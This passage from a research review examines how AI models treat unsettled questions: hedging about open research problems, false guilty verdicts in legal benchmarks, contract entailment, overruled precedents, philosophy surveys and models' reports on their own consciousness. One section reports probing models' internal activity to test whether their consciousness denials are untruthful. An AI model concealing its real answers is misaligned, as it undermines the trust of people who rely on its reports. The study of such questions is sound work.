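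A model that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly on these 40 questions, so Zyskind also tested the models on a mixture of studied and unstudied questions. Their yes-or-no judgments were 89% to 99% accurate. General caution doesn't explain the gap either, because when someone had answered a question and the paper was available, the six models plainly reported this in 88% to 100% of their ordinary answers.

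### Where the hedging comes from

Part of the problem was that the models exaggerated what earlier papers had done. In answers about the 40 questions, they said 43 times that a paper answered all or nearly all of the question. GPT-6 Astra checked these claims separately and found 34 of them wrong. When the models that had made those 34 claims checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the claims.

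Zyskind tested how a closely related paper affects hedging by taking questions that published papers had answered and changing one or two parts of each to make a new, open question. Each model saw the original paper and three others on the same topic. Replacing the original with another paper on the topic, while keeping the other three, reduced hedging from 61% to 33% across the six models and from 70% to 18% for Astra. The Claude models changed much less, possibly because they remembered the original papers. In both conditions, the models judged that more than 90% of the questions had not been studied.

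The answers also depended on how plausible a question sounded. Zyskind combined real scientific terms into questions that nobody had studied. The answers implied that someone had studied at least part of the question in 1% of cases when the combination was nonsense, 7% when it was far-fetched and 19% when it was plausible.

More capable models had larger gaps. Zyskind gave 22 models the same papers and found a correlation of 0.81 between the gap and their scores on a public capability index. The way the gap is calculated explains some of this. If a weak model wrongly judges an open question to be studied, it has no correct judgment to leave out of its answer, so its gap is smaller. But more capable models were also less likely to call the 40 questions open in ordinary answers, with a correlation of −0.75, which the calculation can't explain. Among the 16 current models, the correlation between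 capability and the gap was 0.59, with a wide 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.89.

### What the reporting gap measures

The reporting gap is not an argument from ignorance in either form, because a model that hedges has exaggerated evidence that exists.

The yes-or-no judgments may involve the negative form, however. In one experiment, Zyskind removed the paper that had answered each question and left four others on the same topic. When Astra didn't remember the missing paper, it judged 11 of 14 questions unstudied, and Sonnet judged 9 of 12 unstudied. Four papers are far too few to show that nobody has studied a question. The format didn't let the models answer "I can't tell", although they could express doubt through the probability.

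Some research questions are open because nobody has studied them, but others remain open after decades of work, as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture did until November 2026. If a model says that people have studied one of these long-standing questions, it is correct, but the user still doesn't know whether anyone has settled it. Zyskind's results therefore can't show whether models describe a scientific dispute as unresolved.

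The size of the gap depends on how the AI labellers separated "open" answers from "hedged" ones. They agreed on 87% of ordinary answers overall, but on only 78% of those about the 40 questions when Zyskind supplied the papers. No person checked the labels. An answer like "nobody has done exactly this, but one paper comes close" could be good advice, and two careful readers might label it differently.

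Zyskind tested whether the hedging matters by having other AI models read the answers and advise on the project. When an answer didn't plainly call the question open, the models recommended explaining what the project adds to earlier work 84% of the time, compared with 23% when it did. They recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers. The hedging made the projects seem less original to these readers but rarely pointless. How human researchers would react is unknown.

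The fix was to assemble the answer from a template that begins with the model's yes-or-no judgment, then uses its separate checks of the papers to explain what the closest paper leaves unanswered. With the template, the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question open rose from 8% to 95%. When all six models worked from the same papers, the average rose from 52% to 92%. Asking the models to state their judgment first, without the template, raised the average only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly answered.

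Unsurprisingly, the template worked, since it copies the model's judgment into the answer, including any mistakes. With the shared papers, Claude Fable judged only 82% of the questions unstudied, and 82% of its repaired answers called them open. The repair shows that the models already had the judgment but their usual way of writing obscured it. Its effect on the AI readers was mixed. One pair recommended explaining what the project adds almost as often as before (49% of the time, down from 52%), while another pair did so much less often (39%, down from 70%).

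### Findings stated too broadly

A model can also make an uncertain matter sound settled by dropping the limits on a finding. For example, a trial might report that a drug helped most of the 120 patients who took it, and a summary might turn this into "the drug is effective". *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by humans.

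Newer models in that study tended to do worse than older ones, which resembles Zyskind's result, though all the models tested are now out of date. The study measures whether models accept unsupported claims, but a model can drop "in this trial" from a summary without inferring anything from missing evidence.

Citations can hide the same problem from readers who check only that the cited paper exists. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked citations that three models gave while answering biomedical questions. Nearly all the cited papers and trials existed, but one AI judge found that 15.9% of them didn't support the claim they accompanied, and another put the figure at 10.6%.

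### Why "open" labels expire

OpenBioRQ is a collection of 12,553 biomedical research questions that were unsolved according to their sources, which include papers, trial registries and official lists of research priorities. A model first labelled each question's status based on how its source described it. The model labelled none of them "answered" or "unknown", as one would expect if it simply repeated the sources' descriptions of the questions as unsolved.

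Jeong then looked for later evidence, such as papers that cited the source and results from registered trials. A model judged the questions again and had to cite this evidence for its decisions. In a sample of 200 questions, 56.5% of the labels changed.

The 56.5% figure is not the share of questions that researchers had answered, because a new label could also be "partially answered" or "unknown", and 14% of the sample ended up as "unknown". The first labels were also assigned without considering later evidence, so the changes in the second round reflect the correction of a poor method as well as new results. Still, the result shows that a sentence like "the cause remains unclear" in an old paper is a poor guide to what is known now.

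Biomedical labels therefore need dates as much as labels for conjectures do. If researchers publish a trial's results after a benchmark comes out and the answer key still lists the question as "open", a model that gives the new result loses a mark and an outdated model gains one. Jeong recommends rechecking the labels at regular intervals.

Rechecking can also miss resolved questions. Jeong re-examined 657 of the hardest questions and found no sign that anyone had resolved them. But the check couldn't detect an answer that appeared in a narrative review or a clinical guideline, and Jeong didn't measure how many resolved questions it would miss. We can't conclude that all 657 are still open without a value for *s*, which is unknown. In a separate test, a related check caught all 34 unsuitable items that Jeong had planted, but these were easy to spot, such as completed trials with published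 results.

The questions in OpenBioRQ have no known answers, so it grades each response against a checklist. One question is whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. A good answer must acknowledge that no such treatment has entered clinical trials for the disease, and must not claim that one works.

On the hardest questions, the model GLM-5.1 scored 77.7 out of 100 for avoiding faults such as false certainty, but only 5.5 for acknowledging what was unsettled. GLM-5.1 often failed to attempt an answer, and a response that makes no claims avoids false certainty without explaining what is unknown. Jeong chose these questions partly because GLM-5.1 had failed them. Still, a test that only penalised overconfidence would have made the model look good at handling open questions.

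Some benchmarks aim to get their open questions answered, so that the label "open" no longer applies. *UQ* (Nie et al., 2025) collects 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Models propose answers, other models screen them, and people check those that pass. The best model at the time passed the screen on 15% of the questions, and the first human checks confirmed some of its answers.

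## Tests on criminal accusations, contracts and precedents

Unlike a researcher, who can leave a question open, a court has to decide a case even if the evidence doesn't settle what happened. The law therefore has rules for unproven facts.

### How courts decide when facts stay unproven

In a criminal trial the prosecution normally has the burden of proof, and in many legal systems the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. If doubt remains, the court resolves it in favour of the accused, a principle known as *in dubio pro reo*. Civil standards are often lower. In England and the United States, for example, most claimants only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. Different sides can also bear the burden on different issues in the same trial. In some legal systems a defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it, so missing evidence about their state of mind counts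 against the defence.

A calculation shows why criminal courts use a high standard of proof. Let *g* be the probability that the defendant is guilty, and suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Convicting has an expected harm of 10(1 − *g*) and acquitting has an expected harm of *g*, so convicting has the lower expected harm only if *g* is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Courts don't use an exact number, but any high standard means acquitting some people who probably committed the crime.

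Acquitting a defendant because guilt was not proven follows a rule of decision and is not a fallacy. In Tuzet's terms, the rule concerns what to treat as true. Concluding that the defendant did not commit the crime because guilt was not proven is the negative form of the argument from ignorance. Concluding that the defendant did commit it because nothing rebuts the accusation is the positive form, which also puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

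Researchers measure this last error with the false guilty rate, the share of cases in which a charge is not established but the model says it is. A model that acquits everyone has a false guilty rate of zero, so the rate means little without the wrongful acquittal rate, the share of established charges that the model rejects.

### Adding a defence lawyer

Programs that predict verdicts usually read a description of the facts taken from a court's written judgment. Jeong and Lee (2026) argue in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* that these descriptions repeat the prosecution's account and that models treat it as true. To test this, they collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts, including 2,121 acquittals.

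They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with an existing method called LJPIV. The training cases were Chinese, and a model had rewritten some of them to make the defendant innocent. On similar Chinese cases, the fine-tuned system convicted 9.29% of innocent defendants. On the Korean cases, it convicted 82.93% of innocent defendants and acquitted 50.12% of guilty ones, so it convicted innocent people more often than guilty people.

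Jeong and Lee think the system had learned to detect the conspicuous signs of innocence that rewriting introduces. In one rewritten case, a man chokes his wife until she stops reacting, supposedly to keep her from jumping off a building. But the Korean cases also came from another country's courts, which may explain part of the drop.

Their own method, OBJECTION, needs no training. One model plays both a judge and a defence lawyer, and the judge considers three questions in turn:

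- Does the act meet the definition of the offence?
- Did something justify it, such as self-defence?
- Was the person responsible, given their age and mental state?

For each question, the judge gives a provisional answer and the lawyer then argues for the defendant. The judge decides again, accepting only defence points that fit the facts. The judge acquits as soon as one answer favours the defendant.

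With this method, Qwen2.5-7B had a false guilty rate of 16.69% on the Korean cases. The same model had a rate of 84.49% when it answered the three questions without a lawyer, which is the fairest comparison. The table gives the false guilty rate, then the wrongful acquittal rate, in percent.

| Model, on the Korean cases | Without the lawyer | With the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.49 / 9.99 | 16.69 / 31.29 |
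| Gemma 2 9B | 90.19 / 1.16 | 29.89 / 36.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.73 / 45.08 | 46.39 / 19.05 |

The lawyer made Qwen acquit many more guilty people, but its error rate across all Korean cases still fell from about 56% to 22%. On the rewritten Chinese cases, the false guilty rate fell from 53.21% to 10.71%, while wrongful acquittals rose from 3.93% to 33.93%. With Llama, the lawyer instead increased convictions of both innocent and guilty defendants in the Korean cases. With GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, the false guilty rate fell only slightly, from 59.71% to 58.46%.

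The lawyer probably doesn't make the model better at weighing evidence. Jeong and Lee describe it as a counterweight that moves the point at which the model convicts. When they added it to the fine-tuned system and tested the result on another set of Chinese cases, the system acquitted 99.60% of the guilty defendants. Some of Qwen's wrongful acquittals were also simple slips. Most of the wrongful acquittals occurred at the first question, and in about 68% of those, the model reasoned that the act met the definition of the offence but gave the opposite label.

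A model can reach a false guilty verdict in these cases without arguing from ignorance. Only 189 of the 1,464 cases in which the court found no offence have the keyword "lack of proof". Others depended on legal questions, such as whether failing to repay a debt was fraud, and a model that convicts the debtor may have misunderstood the law. If the prosecution's description states as fact that the defendant lied to a lender, a model that finds fraud may also have drawn a reasonable conclusion from a one-sided text. The false guilty rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the models treated an accusation as true because nothing rebutted it.

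### From full evidence to a bare allegation

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, came closer to testing that inference by removing evidence from a case while keeping the accusation. Their dataset, CAIL-MC, has two parts. The first contains 11,478 matched pairs covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. In each pair, one version of the case establishes the charge, and the other changes a decisive condition so that the charge no longer holds. For example, the defendant may now have been fending off an attack or too young to be criminally responsible. A language model wrote the changes, criminal-law students reviewed every pair, and a law professor settled their disagreements.

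These pairs test whether a model notices a fact that defeats the charge. The second part tests what it does when evidence is missing. It contains 70 cases from a collection called LeCaRD and 200 from another called Criminal-S, each in four versions:

- The full version includes all the facts that support the charge.
- The partial but sufficient version leaves out only facts that the charge doesn't need.
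- The partial and insufficient version leaves out support for at least one necessary condition, without suggesting that the condition was false.
- The bare allegation says only "The defendant is accused of being involved in", followed by the name of the charge.

The charge is established in the first two versions but not in the last two. Wang and colleagues tried to keep the two partial versions similar in length so that a model couldn't tell them apart by length alone.

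They ran several methods on Qwen3-8B. The table gives the false guilty rate, then the wrongful acquittal rate, in percent. An "acquittal" here means only that the model said the facts did not establish the charge.

| Method | LeCaRD | Criminal-S |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 85.00 / 3.57 | 63.00 / 3.25 |
| Fine-tuned on the matched pairs | 94.29 / 6.43 | 96.50 / 1.50 |
| OBJECTION's defence lawyer | 15.00 / 37.86 | 20.50 / 32.75 |
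| Selective edit (PROSE) | 45.71 / 13.57 | 49.50 / 13.75 |

After fine-tuning, the model reached 98.87% accuracy on cases it hadn't seen from the matched pairs. Its accuracy on the two evidence sets was only 50% and 51%, about what it would have scored by calling every charge established.

### What fine-tuning taught the model

Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut that worked only because of how they had built the pairs. To check whether the change of source had caused the result, they rewrote the 1,150 guilty cases in their own test set with all, some or none of the facts. The table shows the percentage of texts that each version of Qwen3-8B classified as establishing the charge.

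| Version of the model | Bare allegation | Some of the facts | All of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 93.8 | 94.8 | 97.7 |
| Untuned, with a stricter cut-off | 0.2 | 34.8 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 100.0 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Selective edit | 10.3 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

The fine-tuned model convicted on every bare allegation. It scored "established" above "not established" by a slightly larger margin on bare allegations than on complete cases. Requiring a larger margin before convicting didn't help, because a cut-off that reduced convictions on bare allegations to 12.5% also reduced convictions on complete cases to 18.7%.

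These results fit the shortcut hypothesis but don't identify the shortcut, though the design of the pairs suggests one. Whenever a charge failed in training, the text contained a reason, such as an attack, a psychiatric evaluation or an altered detail of the offence. A model could do well by answering "established" unless it found such a reason. This rule treats a charge as true until something in the text disproves it, which is the positive form of the argument from ignorance. A model following it would answer "established" for any allegation presented without a defence.

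Training on these pairs doesn't always have this effect. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on them with LJPIV, which uses separate questions for the offence, justification and responsibility, the model made the opposite error, rejecting 80.71% of the supported charges from LeCaRD and 87.75% of those from Criminal-S. In both cases, the model didn't learn to notice missing evidence from data that was good for training it to notice defences.

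### What the selective edit achieved

PROSE tries to correct false guilty verdicts without making the model more lenient in general. Wang and colleagues took matched pairs that the model already judges correctly and compared its internal activity just before it answered each version. The average difference gave them a direction that pushes the model towards "not established". Adding this direction to the model's internal activity on other cases corrected many false guilty verdicts, but also weakened correct guilty verdicts on the matching versions.

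PROSE therefore adjusts the direction for each case and reduces the part that most affects correct guilty verdicts. It then searches for a small push that changes the wrong verdict. To reproduce these pushes, it calculates a limited change to one layer of the model, with penalties for altering answers that were already right. The model then runs normally, with no extra calls.

In some matched pairs, the untuned model called both versions guilty, and the second verdict was wrong. The edit corrected that verdict in 85.25% of these pairs, and both verdicts were right afterwards in 76.34%. A stricter cut-off for guilty verdicts that corrected as many wrong verdicts also overturned 17.5% of the correct guilty verdicts, compared with 8.5% for the edit. So the edit did more than make the model less likely to convict.

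The edit was less successful when evidence was missing. In both evidence sets, the edited model still judged almost half of the unsupported charges to be established. Its overall accuracy on Criminal-S was 68.4%, barely above the untuned model's 66.9%, because an increase in wrongful acquittals offset most of the reduction in false guilty verdicts. With this model, the defence lawyer was more accurate on both sets, at about 73%, but it is far slower and rejected about a third of the supported charges. With GLM-4-9B, another small model, the edit was more accurate than the lawyer.

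Most of the edited model's remaining errors probably involved partial evidence. On Criminal-S, it leaned towards "not established" for bare allegations but still leaned slightly towards "established" when a necessary fact was missing. This resembles the CROWN-QA results, where models did much better when told that information was missing than when they had to infer the gap.

The bare allegations have an advantage over the Korean judgments because they contain no prosecutor's story that a model could mistake for fact. But they all use the same sentence, so a model's response to that wording could affect all the results. The untuned model was also a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. It called the charge established almost as often for bare allegations as for complete cases, so it may have tended to give that answer regardless of the evidence.

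The experiment also never varies whether anyone tried to rebut the accusation. A tester could add "The defence has offered no evidence" to half of the bare allegations. The charge would remain unproven, so a higher rate of false guilty verdicts in that half would show that the missing rebuttal influenced the model.

### Decisions not to prosecute

Trial records contain few weak cases, since prosecutors drop many of them before trial. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors for *The Cases LJP Never Sees*. A model must choose between prosecution and three reasons for not prosecuting: insufficient evidence, no criminal liability, and a crime too minor to need punishment. Larger models do much better when they have a list of the evidence.

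The label "insufficient evidence" lets a model mark a charge as unproven without calling the suspect innocent. The F1 scores for this label were 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.63 for GPT-5.4, but only 0.02 for the small model GPT-OSS-20B. The large models scored lower on the other two reasons for not prosecuting, with best scores of 0.61 and 0.58. They mainly had trouble applying the law and judging when to be lenient, so these results don't suggest that strong models generally treat an accusation as proof.

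The scores may overstate how well the models weigh evidence, because each case includes its procedural history, such as whether prosecutors sent it back for further investigation. Under Chinese law, prosecutors drop a case for insufficient evidence after further investigation fails to fill the gaps, so the history may be a clue to the answer.

One of Gemini's mistakes shows that a model can convict on weak evidence without arguing from ignorance. A livestock official had certified his nephew's sheep farm for a subsidy of 100,000 yuan, although the farm didn't qualify. The prosecutors dropped the case because they couldn't prove beyond reasonable doubt that the official intended to take the money. He denied it and had never controlled the funds. Gemini recommended prosecution because it overestimated the evidence against him, treating his part in the application as conclusive evidence of intent.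 It didn't rely on the lack of evidence in his favor.

Lu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for choosing the correct label. When they made insufficient-evidence cases 55% of the training data, the model found 91% of such cases in the test, up from 24% before training. However, only 8% of the cases it labelled this way actually had insufficient evidence, down from 64%. The test set consists mostly of prosecutions, so any overuse of the label sharply lowers this percentage, but the model had clearly learned to use the label more often without learning when it applied. The fine-tuned model tended to make the opposite error, convicting on bare allegations.

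### What a contract leaves unsaid

Contracts raise the same problem without an accusation or a presumption of innocence. ContractNLI is a benchmark of 607 non-disclosure agreements in which a model has to say whether a passage entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. In *Know Your Limits*, a different team (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled part of it according to strict logic. A passage entails a statement only if the statement can't be false when the passage is true. If the passage neither entails nor contradicts the statement, the label is "neutral", meaning the passage doesn't determine whether the statement is true.

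This changed 109 labels, 71 of them from "entailed" to "neutral" and 18 from "contradicted" to "neutral". For example, one contract lets the recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". That doesn't strictly entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose.

The team tested five models in several ways. In one, they gave the model the annotators' guidelines and asked for a label. In another, the model translated the text into logical formulas and then reported what a logic solver would conclude from them. The table shows how often each model labeled a neutral item "entailed", followed by how often it made the reverse error, both as percentages of all items.

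| Model | Guidelines only | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 / 2.5 | 8.9 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 / 9.8 | 2.9 / 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 / 6.5 | 7.4 / 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 / 1.3 | 15.4 / 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 / 4.2 | 18.8 / 6.7 |

With the guidelines alone, every model's most common error was calling a neutral statement entailed. With logical formulas, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS made the opposite error much more often, calling entailed statements neutral. Wang and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their statement that the first error dominated across all models and methods.

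As with the labels for scientific claims, an answer of "entailed" for a neutral statement doesn't show whether the model used the positive form or accepted the statement for another reason. The models also labeled some neutral statements as contradicted (10.5% of all items for Claude with the guidelines), which could be the negative form. Asking for formal logic doesn't show the reason either, because the models often reported results that differed from what a real solver produced from the same formulas.

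A more basic objection to counting these answers as errors is that lawyers legitimately supply assumptions that a contract leaves out. For instance, they normally assume that a contractual duty doesn't require anyone to break the law. Some of the new labels are very strict. One contract covers all information, regardless of how someone discloses it. The researchers labelled the statement that confidential information may include "verbally conveyed information" as neutral because the contract doesn't say that speech is a form of disclosure, though few lawyers would hesitate to accept the statement.

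The two annotators also found the boundary difficult. They agreed on 81% of the items, and most of their disagreements were between "entailed" and "neutral". The guidelines told the models to rely only on the passage and not to add legal knowledge, so a model that used such knowledge to fill a gap in the passage did not follow the instructions. But that is weak evidence that the model would give a client bad advice, since a client would normally want the gap filled.

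A fairer test would state which assumptions the model may use, just as ClosureBench states which information is complete. Wang and colleagues moved toward this by rewriting some statements so that they no longer needed the missing assumption. In the example above, "verbally conveyed information" became "recorded information", which the contract plainly covers. For practical use, they suggest that a solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the answer from "neutral", and that a lawyer then decide whether to accept them.

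### When a court overrules itself

The US Supreme Court can change settled law by overruling its earlier decisions, as it did in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) with decisions from 1987 and 1989. A model that treats overruled decisions as still binding will misstate the law.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases. They gave each model the full text of the later decision and asked which cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all of them 73% of the time, and GPT-5 71%. GPT-5 answered correctly for 82% of the decisions since 1954 but for only 35% of the 17 from before 1882.

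The researchers also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always "true", but Gemini gave it only 42% of the time and GPT-5 75%. Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times, treating a settled question as open, while GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times and "false" 55 times.

GPT-5's errors may be examples of the negative form of the argument. It may have found no statement that the court had overruled the earlier case and concluded that the court hadn't. A careful reader of the complete decision could reasonably infer this, since a court that overrules a case normally says so. GPT-5's mistake would then be missing the passage. The median decision is about 17,600 words long, and a model that misses the crucial passage has a low *s* in the Bayesian formula, so its failure to find an overruling is weak evidence that there was none.

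When Zhang and colleagues asked instead whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly answered "false" every time. They could do this from the dates alone, so their answers don't show that they understood the decisions. A more useful control would ask about a case that the court discussed but did not overrule. All of these models are now out of date. The test also gave them the overruling decision, so it doesn't measure how often a model relies on an overruled case when it answers from memory.

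## Questions philosophers have not settled

Philosophy has nothing that can end a dispute the way a court ruling or a mathematical proof can. A tester who asks a model whether people have free will therefore has no answer key.

Some philosophical theses have also lasted for centuries because no observation could refute them. Idealists hold that everything is mental, but they expect to see, hear and touch exactly what everyone else does. For any experiment on idealism, *s* in the Bayesian formula equals *f*, so idealism's survival is no evidence for it. Only arguments can count against it, and philosophers often dispute those arguments.

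### What a good answer about free will contains

Suppose a user tells a model, "No one has shown that free will is an illusion, so we have it." This is the positive form of the argument from ignorance. The same reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, since no one has shown that we do have free will. A good answer would point this out and then ask what would count as a disproof.

Whether determinism would rule out free will depends on what "free will" means. Compatibilists think a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it, for example because the person acted on their own desires without compulsion. Libertarians, in the non-political sense, think that a free choice can't be determined by earlier events and that people do make free choices. A proof that earlier events determine every choice would refute the libertarians but not the compatibilists, so the lack of such a proof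 has no bearing on whether we have the compatibilist kind of free will.

The model may also take a side. "You probably have free will in the compatibilist sense, because you often act on your own reasons" is a reasonable answer if the model adds that some philosophers reject this definition of free will. A model that reaches the same conclusion because nobody has disproved it commits the fallacy of arguing from ignorance. A tester can therefore grade the reasoning without knowing which view is true.

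### Expert opinion as a yardstick

When a question has no answer key, the usual substitute is the spread of expert opinion. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, in which 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited, answered at least 50 of 100 questions. On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that we have no free will.

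Some questions divide philosophers almost evenly. In one survey, 42.3% said that time travel is metaphysically possible and 41.0% said it is impossible. Philosophers agree much more about the external world. In the same survey, 79.5% chose "non-skeptical realism", roughly the view that a world exists outside our minds and that we can know about it, while only 6.6% chose idealism and 5.4% scepticism. But they agree much less about how to defend realism. When asked for the strongest response to the sceptic, no more than 22.8% chose the same one.

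Agreement among philosophers isn't proof. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that the majority view is a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Individual philosophers also seldom change their views, so a majority may partly reflect how they were trained. Among people who answered the survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points. About 80% of the respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers, and the survey included no questions drawn from non-Western traditions.

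The survey can still be used to grade a model's claims about how far philosophers disagree. The claim "philosophers agree that time travel is impossible" is wrong even if time travel is impossible. By this standard, a response in favor of a minority view is not an error if it makes clear that most philosophers reject that view.

### Models that answered the survey

In January 2025, the forum post *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* gave the survey's 40 main questions to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2. The prompt was "How would you answer these philosophical questions if you had opinions on them?" The table compares some of the models' answers with those of the philosophers surveyed.

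| Question | Philosophers (%) | The five models |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world? | Realism 79.5, idealism 6.6, scepticism 5.4 | All realism |
| Is there a God? | Atheism 66.9, theism 18.9 | All atheism |
| Do we have free will? | Compatibilism 59.2, libertarianism 18.8, no free will 11.2 | All compatibilism |
| Do laws of nature only describe regularities (the Humean view)? | No 54.3, yes 31.3 | Four yes, one no |
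| Do abstract objects such as numbers exist? | No 41.9, yes 38.4 | Four yes, one no |
| Is it permissible to eat meat? | Yes 48.0, no 44.9 | Two yes, three no |

Five philosophers chosen at random from the survey would all be compatibilists only about 7% of the time (0.592⁵ ≈ 0.07). But the models' agreement doesn't show that they treat the question as settled, because models that gave the most popular answer would also agree. Popularity can't explain every answer, though, since four of the five models chose the Humean view of laws, which fewer than a third of philosophers accept.

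The short reasons the models gave with their answers are more revealing. All five supported atheism by citing a lack of evidence for God. Grok-2's entire reason was "Lack of empirical evidence for a deity's existence." This looks like the negative form of the argument from ignorance. It could be a good argument if a God would probably have left evidence, but none of the models stated that premise. Gemini also cited the problem of evil, which is a positive argument against God's existence. Claude said that it couldn't "definitively disprove a deity" and called its position agnostic atheism, so it may have meant only that it lacked belief.

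DeepSeek-R1's reason for accepting an external world was "Trust in perception, barring evidence of deception." This is closer to the positive form, since it accepts perception until something counts against it. But it could also be a presumption about what to rely on, which many philosophers would defend. One-line answers include too little reasoning to show which reading is right.

The philosopher David Freeborn has since given the survey to various models. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes the results without giving figures. Most of the models often agreed on questions that divide philosophers, which surprised Freeborn because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. They also favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. Freeborn warns against calling such answers beliefs, since a model may be playing a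 role and may change its answer under pressure.

These tests can't show how often models take a side when nobody asks them to. In the forum test, the models took a side on nearly every question, but they had been told to answer as if they had opinions. *The AIs seem like EAs*, which compares models' moral advice with the priorities of the effective altruism movement, has a similar limit. Eight of the ten 2026 models and settings it covers put global health first when asked where they would give money. For its other question, about which jobs are morally best, the models were told that people disagree but that they should "pick an answer", so their answers don't show that they treat the question as settled.

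### Models playing philosophers

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models profiles of 277 real philosophers, with details such as their specialisms and where they took their doctorates, and had the models answer questions as each philosopher. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models'. Shi and Haupt conclude that models create an artificial consensus.

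Part of this effect would occur even if the models estimated the level of disagreement perfectly. If 60% of the philosophers with a certain profile are compatibilists, the best single guess for each of them is "compatibilist", so a model that always makes the best guess will give that answer for all of them. Shi and Haupt set the models to give their most probable answer, which makes this more likely. Asking the models directly what share of philosophers hold each view would avoid the problem.

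Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on philosophers' responses to the 2009 survey. The relationships between the model's answers to different questions became more realistic, but the variance of its answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, further below the real philosophers' 0.062.

Simulations of the general public show a similar loss of disagreement on moral questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated Singaporeans' answers with real answers to the World Values Survey. On average, the simulated answers had only about 24% of the real spread, and on each of seven ethical questions, every simulated person gave the same answer. The simulated answers kept about 70% of the spread on homosexuality, which the paper describes as Singapore's one live moral division. The models could represent this disagreement, perhaps because their training text often describes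 it.

### Answers that change with the wording

If a model's position depends on how a user phrases the question, its confidence in that position is poor evidence of whether philosophers have settled the matter. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on a benchmark that primed models with one kind of ethics before giving them moral dilemmas. After priming with rule-based ethics, the models became much more sceptical of arguments that the ends justify the means. Priming in the other direction had a weaker effect.

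Models can give conflicting answers even to a single dilemma. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translated models' responses into formal logic and looked for contradictions. For example, models were asked whether to dismiss a remorseful employee who had repeatedly broken company rules. One response treated exploring alternatives first as an obligation, which was inconsistent with the other responses. Some contradictions may come from the translation, since "you should consider alternatives" can express friendly advice or a strict duty.

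Another model's arguments can also change an answer. A commenter on *LLMs' views on philosophy 2026* (2026) passed messages between GPT-5, which defended moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts), and Claude Opus 4.1, which opposed it. Opus eventually conceded. This is a single anecdote, and Opus may have conceded because GPT-5 made a good argument or only because Opus ran out of replies, as models did when challengers attacked their claim to know anything.

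### What models say about their own consciousness

Whether language models are conscious is an open question, and developers directly influence how a model answers it. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked open models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families more than a hundred questions about consciousness and experience. The models consistently attributed consciousness to humans and denied having it themselves.

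Kaiser and Enderby then used classifiers, small programs trained to estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. The classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This makes it less likely that the models were hiding a different answer, but the denials could still be wrong, because training could have shaped both the internal activity and the words. The largest model tested had 120 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

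*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that developers train models to deny consciousness. In its experiment, 115 models each answered questions about their preferences, wrote something creative on a subject of their choice, and completed a survey about their experience. Models that began with a denial were more likely to end with one, while those that chose to write about consciousness were less likely to. The paper takes this as a sign that denial depends on context. It could also mean that models tend to stay consistent with what they have just written, in which case their claims of consciousness are no more trustworthy than their denials.

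*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) applies the same doubt to any statement about an inner state. Such a statement is evidence of the state only if the state helps to produce it. If the training data produced the statement, it is evidence about the training data.

According to a forum post by Diacoumis, OpenAI changed its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, so that the model expresses uncertainty about whether it is conscious instead of denying it. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered* describes a similar position from OpenAI's Joanne Jang, who neither claimed nor denied that ChatGPT is conscious. Jang separated whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to people.

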